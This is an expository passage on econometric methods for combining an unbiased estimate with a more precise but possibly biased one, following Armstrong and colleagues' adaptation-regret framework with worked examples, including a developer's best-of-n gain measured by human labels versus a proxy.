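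If the researcher knew that the bias was at most B in either direction, they could use the estimator with the smallest worst-case mean squared error for that bound. Armstrong and colleagues call someone with this knowledge an oracle. They measure any other estimator by its adaptation regret:

A(B) = (its worst mean squared error when |b| ≤ B) / (the oracle's worst mean squared error when |b| ≤ B)

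The best adaptive estimator minimizes the largest ratio over every B from zero to infinity. This is a minimax regret rule that measures regret as a ratio, so the units don't matter.

The problem reduces to an ordinary minimax problem. The error of an oracle that knows B grows with B, so when the bias is b, an estimator compares worst with the oracle at B = |b|. The researcher can therefore divide the estimator's squared error at each b by that oracle's error and minimize the largest ratio.

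The exact solution needs a computer, but a simple formula comes close:

1. Divide the difference between the two estimates by its standard error, and call the result T.
2. Give the unbiased estimate a weight of T²/(T² + τ), and give the precise estimate the rest.
3. Choose τ to make the largest adaptation regret as small as possible. It depends only on how precise the two estimates are.

Their main example is the effect of an additional newspaper on voter turnout in US presidential elections. The unbiased estimate is 0.43 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.14. The precise estimate is 0.24, with a standard error of 0.09. T is about −1.75 and the best τ is 1.73, so the unbiased estimate gets a weight of 64%, and the combined estimate is 0.36.

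| Method | Estimate | Largest excess error, compared with the oracle | Largest excess error, compared with the unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased estimate only | 0.43 | 145% | 0 |
| Precise estimate only | 0.24 | unlimited | unlimited |
| Test first, then choose one | 0.24 | 134% | 87% |
| Best adaptive estimator | 0.36 | 44% | 39% |
| Formula above | 0.36 | 50% | 25% |

The third method, common in economics, uses the precise estimate unless the difference is statistically significant. (The paper's text gives somewhat lower figures for this method, 118% and 75%.) The method does worst when the bias is about two standard errors, because the test then often misses a bias large enough to matter. The adaptive estimators avoid this by shifting weight gradually.

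If a researcher assumes the bias is at most B, the error of the estimator designed for B grows without limit as the true bias rises above B. The adaptive estimator's error stays bounded because the estimator gives almost all the weight to the unbiased estimate once the biased and unbiased estimates clearly disagree.

Suppose a developer estimates the gain from best-of-6 at 0.70 from labels, with a standard error of 0.10, and at 0.80 from a proxy-based forecast, with a standard error of 0.064. The relative precision is about the same as in the newspaper example. Assuming the forecast would be the best available estimate if it were unbiased, the formula gives the labels about half the weight, and the combined estimate is 0.75. If the label estimate were 0.30 instead, it would get 96% of the weight, and the combined estimate would be 0.32.

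Adaptation improves the estimate but can't provide a correspondingly tighter guarantee. Armstrong and colleagues note that any confidence interval that is valid for every possible bias must be about as wide as the one from the unbiased estimate alone, even if the bias is zero. A developer who plans for the worst case and needs a guaranteed minimum gain therefore benefits little from this method without some limit on the bias.

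The method does much worse when one estimate is far more precise than the other. In an example on how an extra year of schooling affects earnings, the unbiased estimate is 0.102 and the precise one is 0.071, but the unbiased estimate's standard error is about 80 times as large. Ignoring the precise estimate could make the error more than 6,000 times the oracle's. The adaptive estimator avoids this by returning the precise estimate, 0.071, but its error could then be more than five times that of the unbiased estimate.

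Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone worried about bias would accept this. They suggest capping the risk, for example at 50% above that of the unbiased estimate, which gives an estimate of 0.080 or 0.085, depending on the version. With that cap, the adaptation regret is again very large, at over 15,000%.

Developers could easily face this case. A proxy can score millions of outputs, so its average has almost no sampling error, while 50 human labels have a standard error of about 0.14. In the schooling example, one of the adaptive methods ignores any difference below about two standard errors. With the same threshold here, it would ignore a bias of up to 0.29, which is nearly as large as the 0.31 gain that a fragile proxy can provide in the running example.

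Andrews and colleagues extend the idea to someone who doesn't know how much to worry about misspecification, where a smaller penalty weight λ means more worry. They look for one estimator whose risk is close to that of the best estimator for each λ. In one example, the precise estimate has a variance of 1 if the model is right, and the robust estimate has a variance of 2 regardless of λ. Compared with the best estimator for a given λ, always using the robust estimate can double the risk, and always using the precise one can increase it without limit. A combination of the two keeps the increase to about 50%, and simple formulas like the one above do nearly as well as much more flexible ones. They leave open whether a 50% increase is acceptable in exchange for not having to choose λ.

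The same ratio applies to the choice of pressure. An oracle who knows only that β is at most B would follow the worst-case rule and guarantee a gain of 1/(4B). If B could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, the developer can guarantee 64% of the oracle's gain by choosing d = 1, which also guarantees the largest share of the ideal gain. If B could be anything from 0.05 to 1.6, the best choice is d = 0.61, and the guaranteed share of the oracle's gain falls to 12%. Armstrong and colleagues argue that when adapting to an unknown bound performs this much worse than knowing it, the researcher can't avoid a trade-off in choosing the bound.
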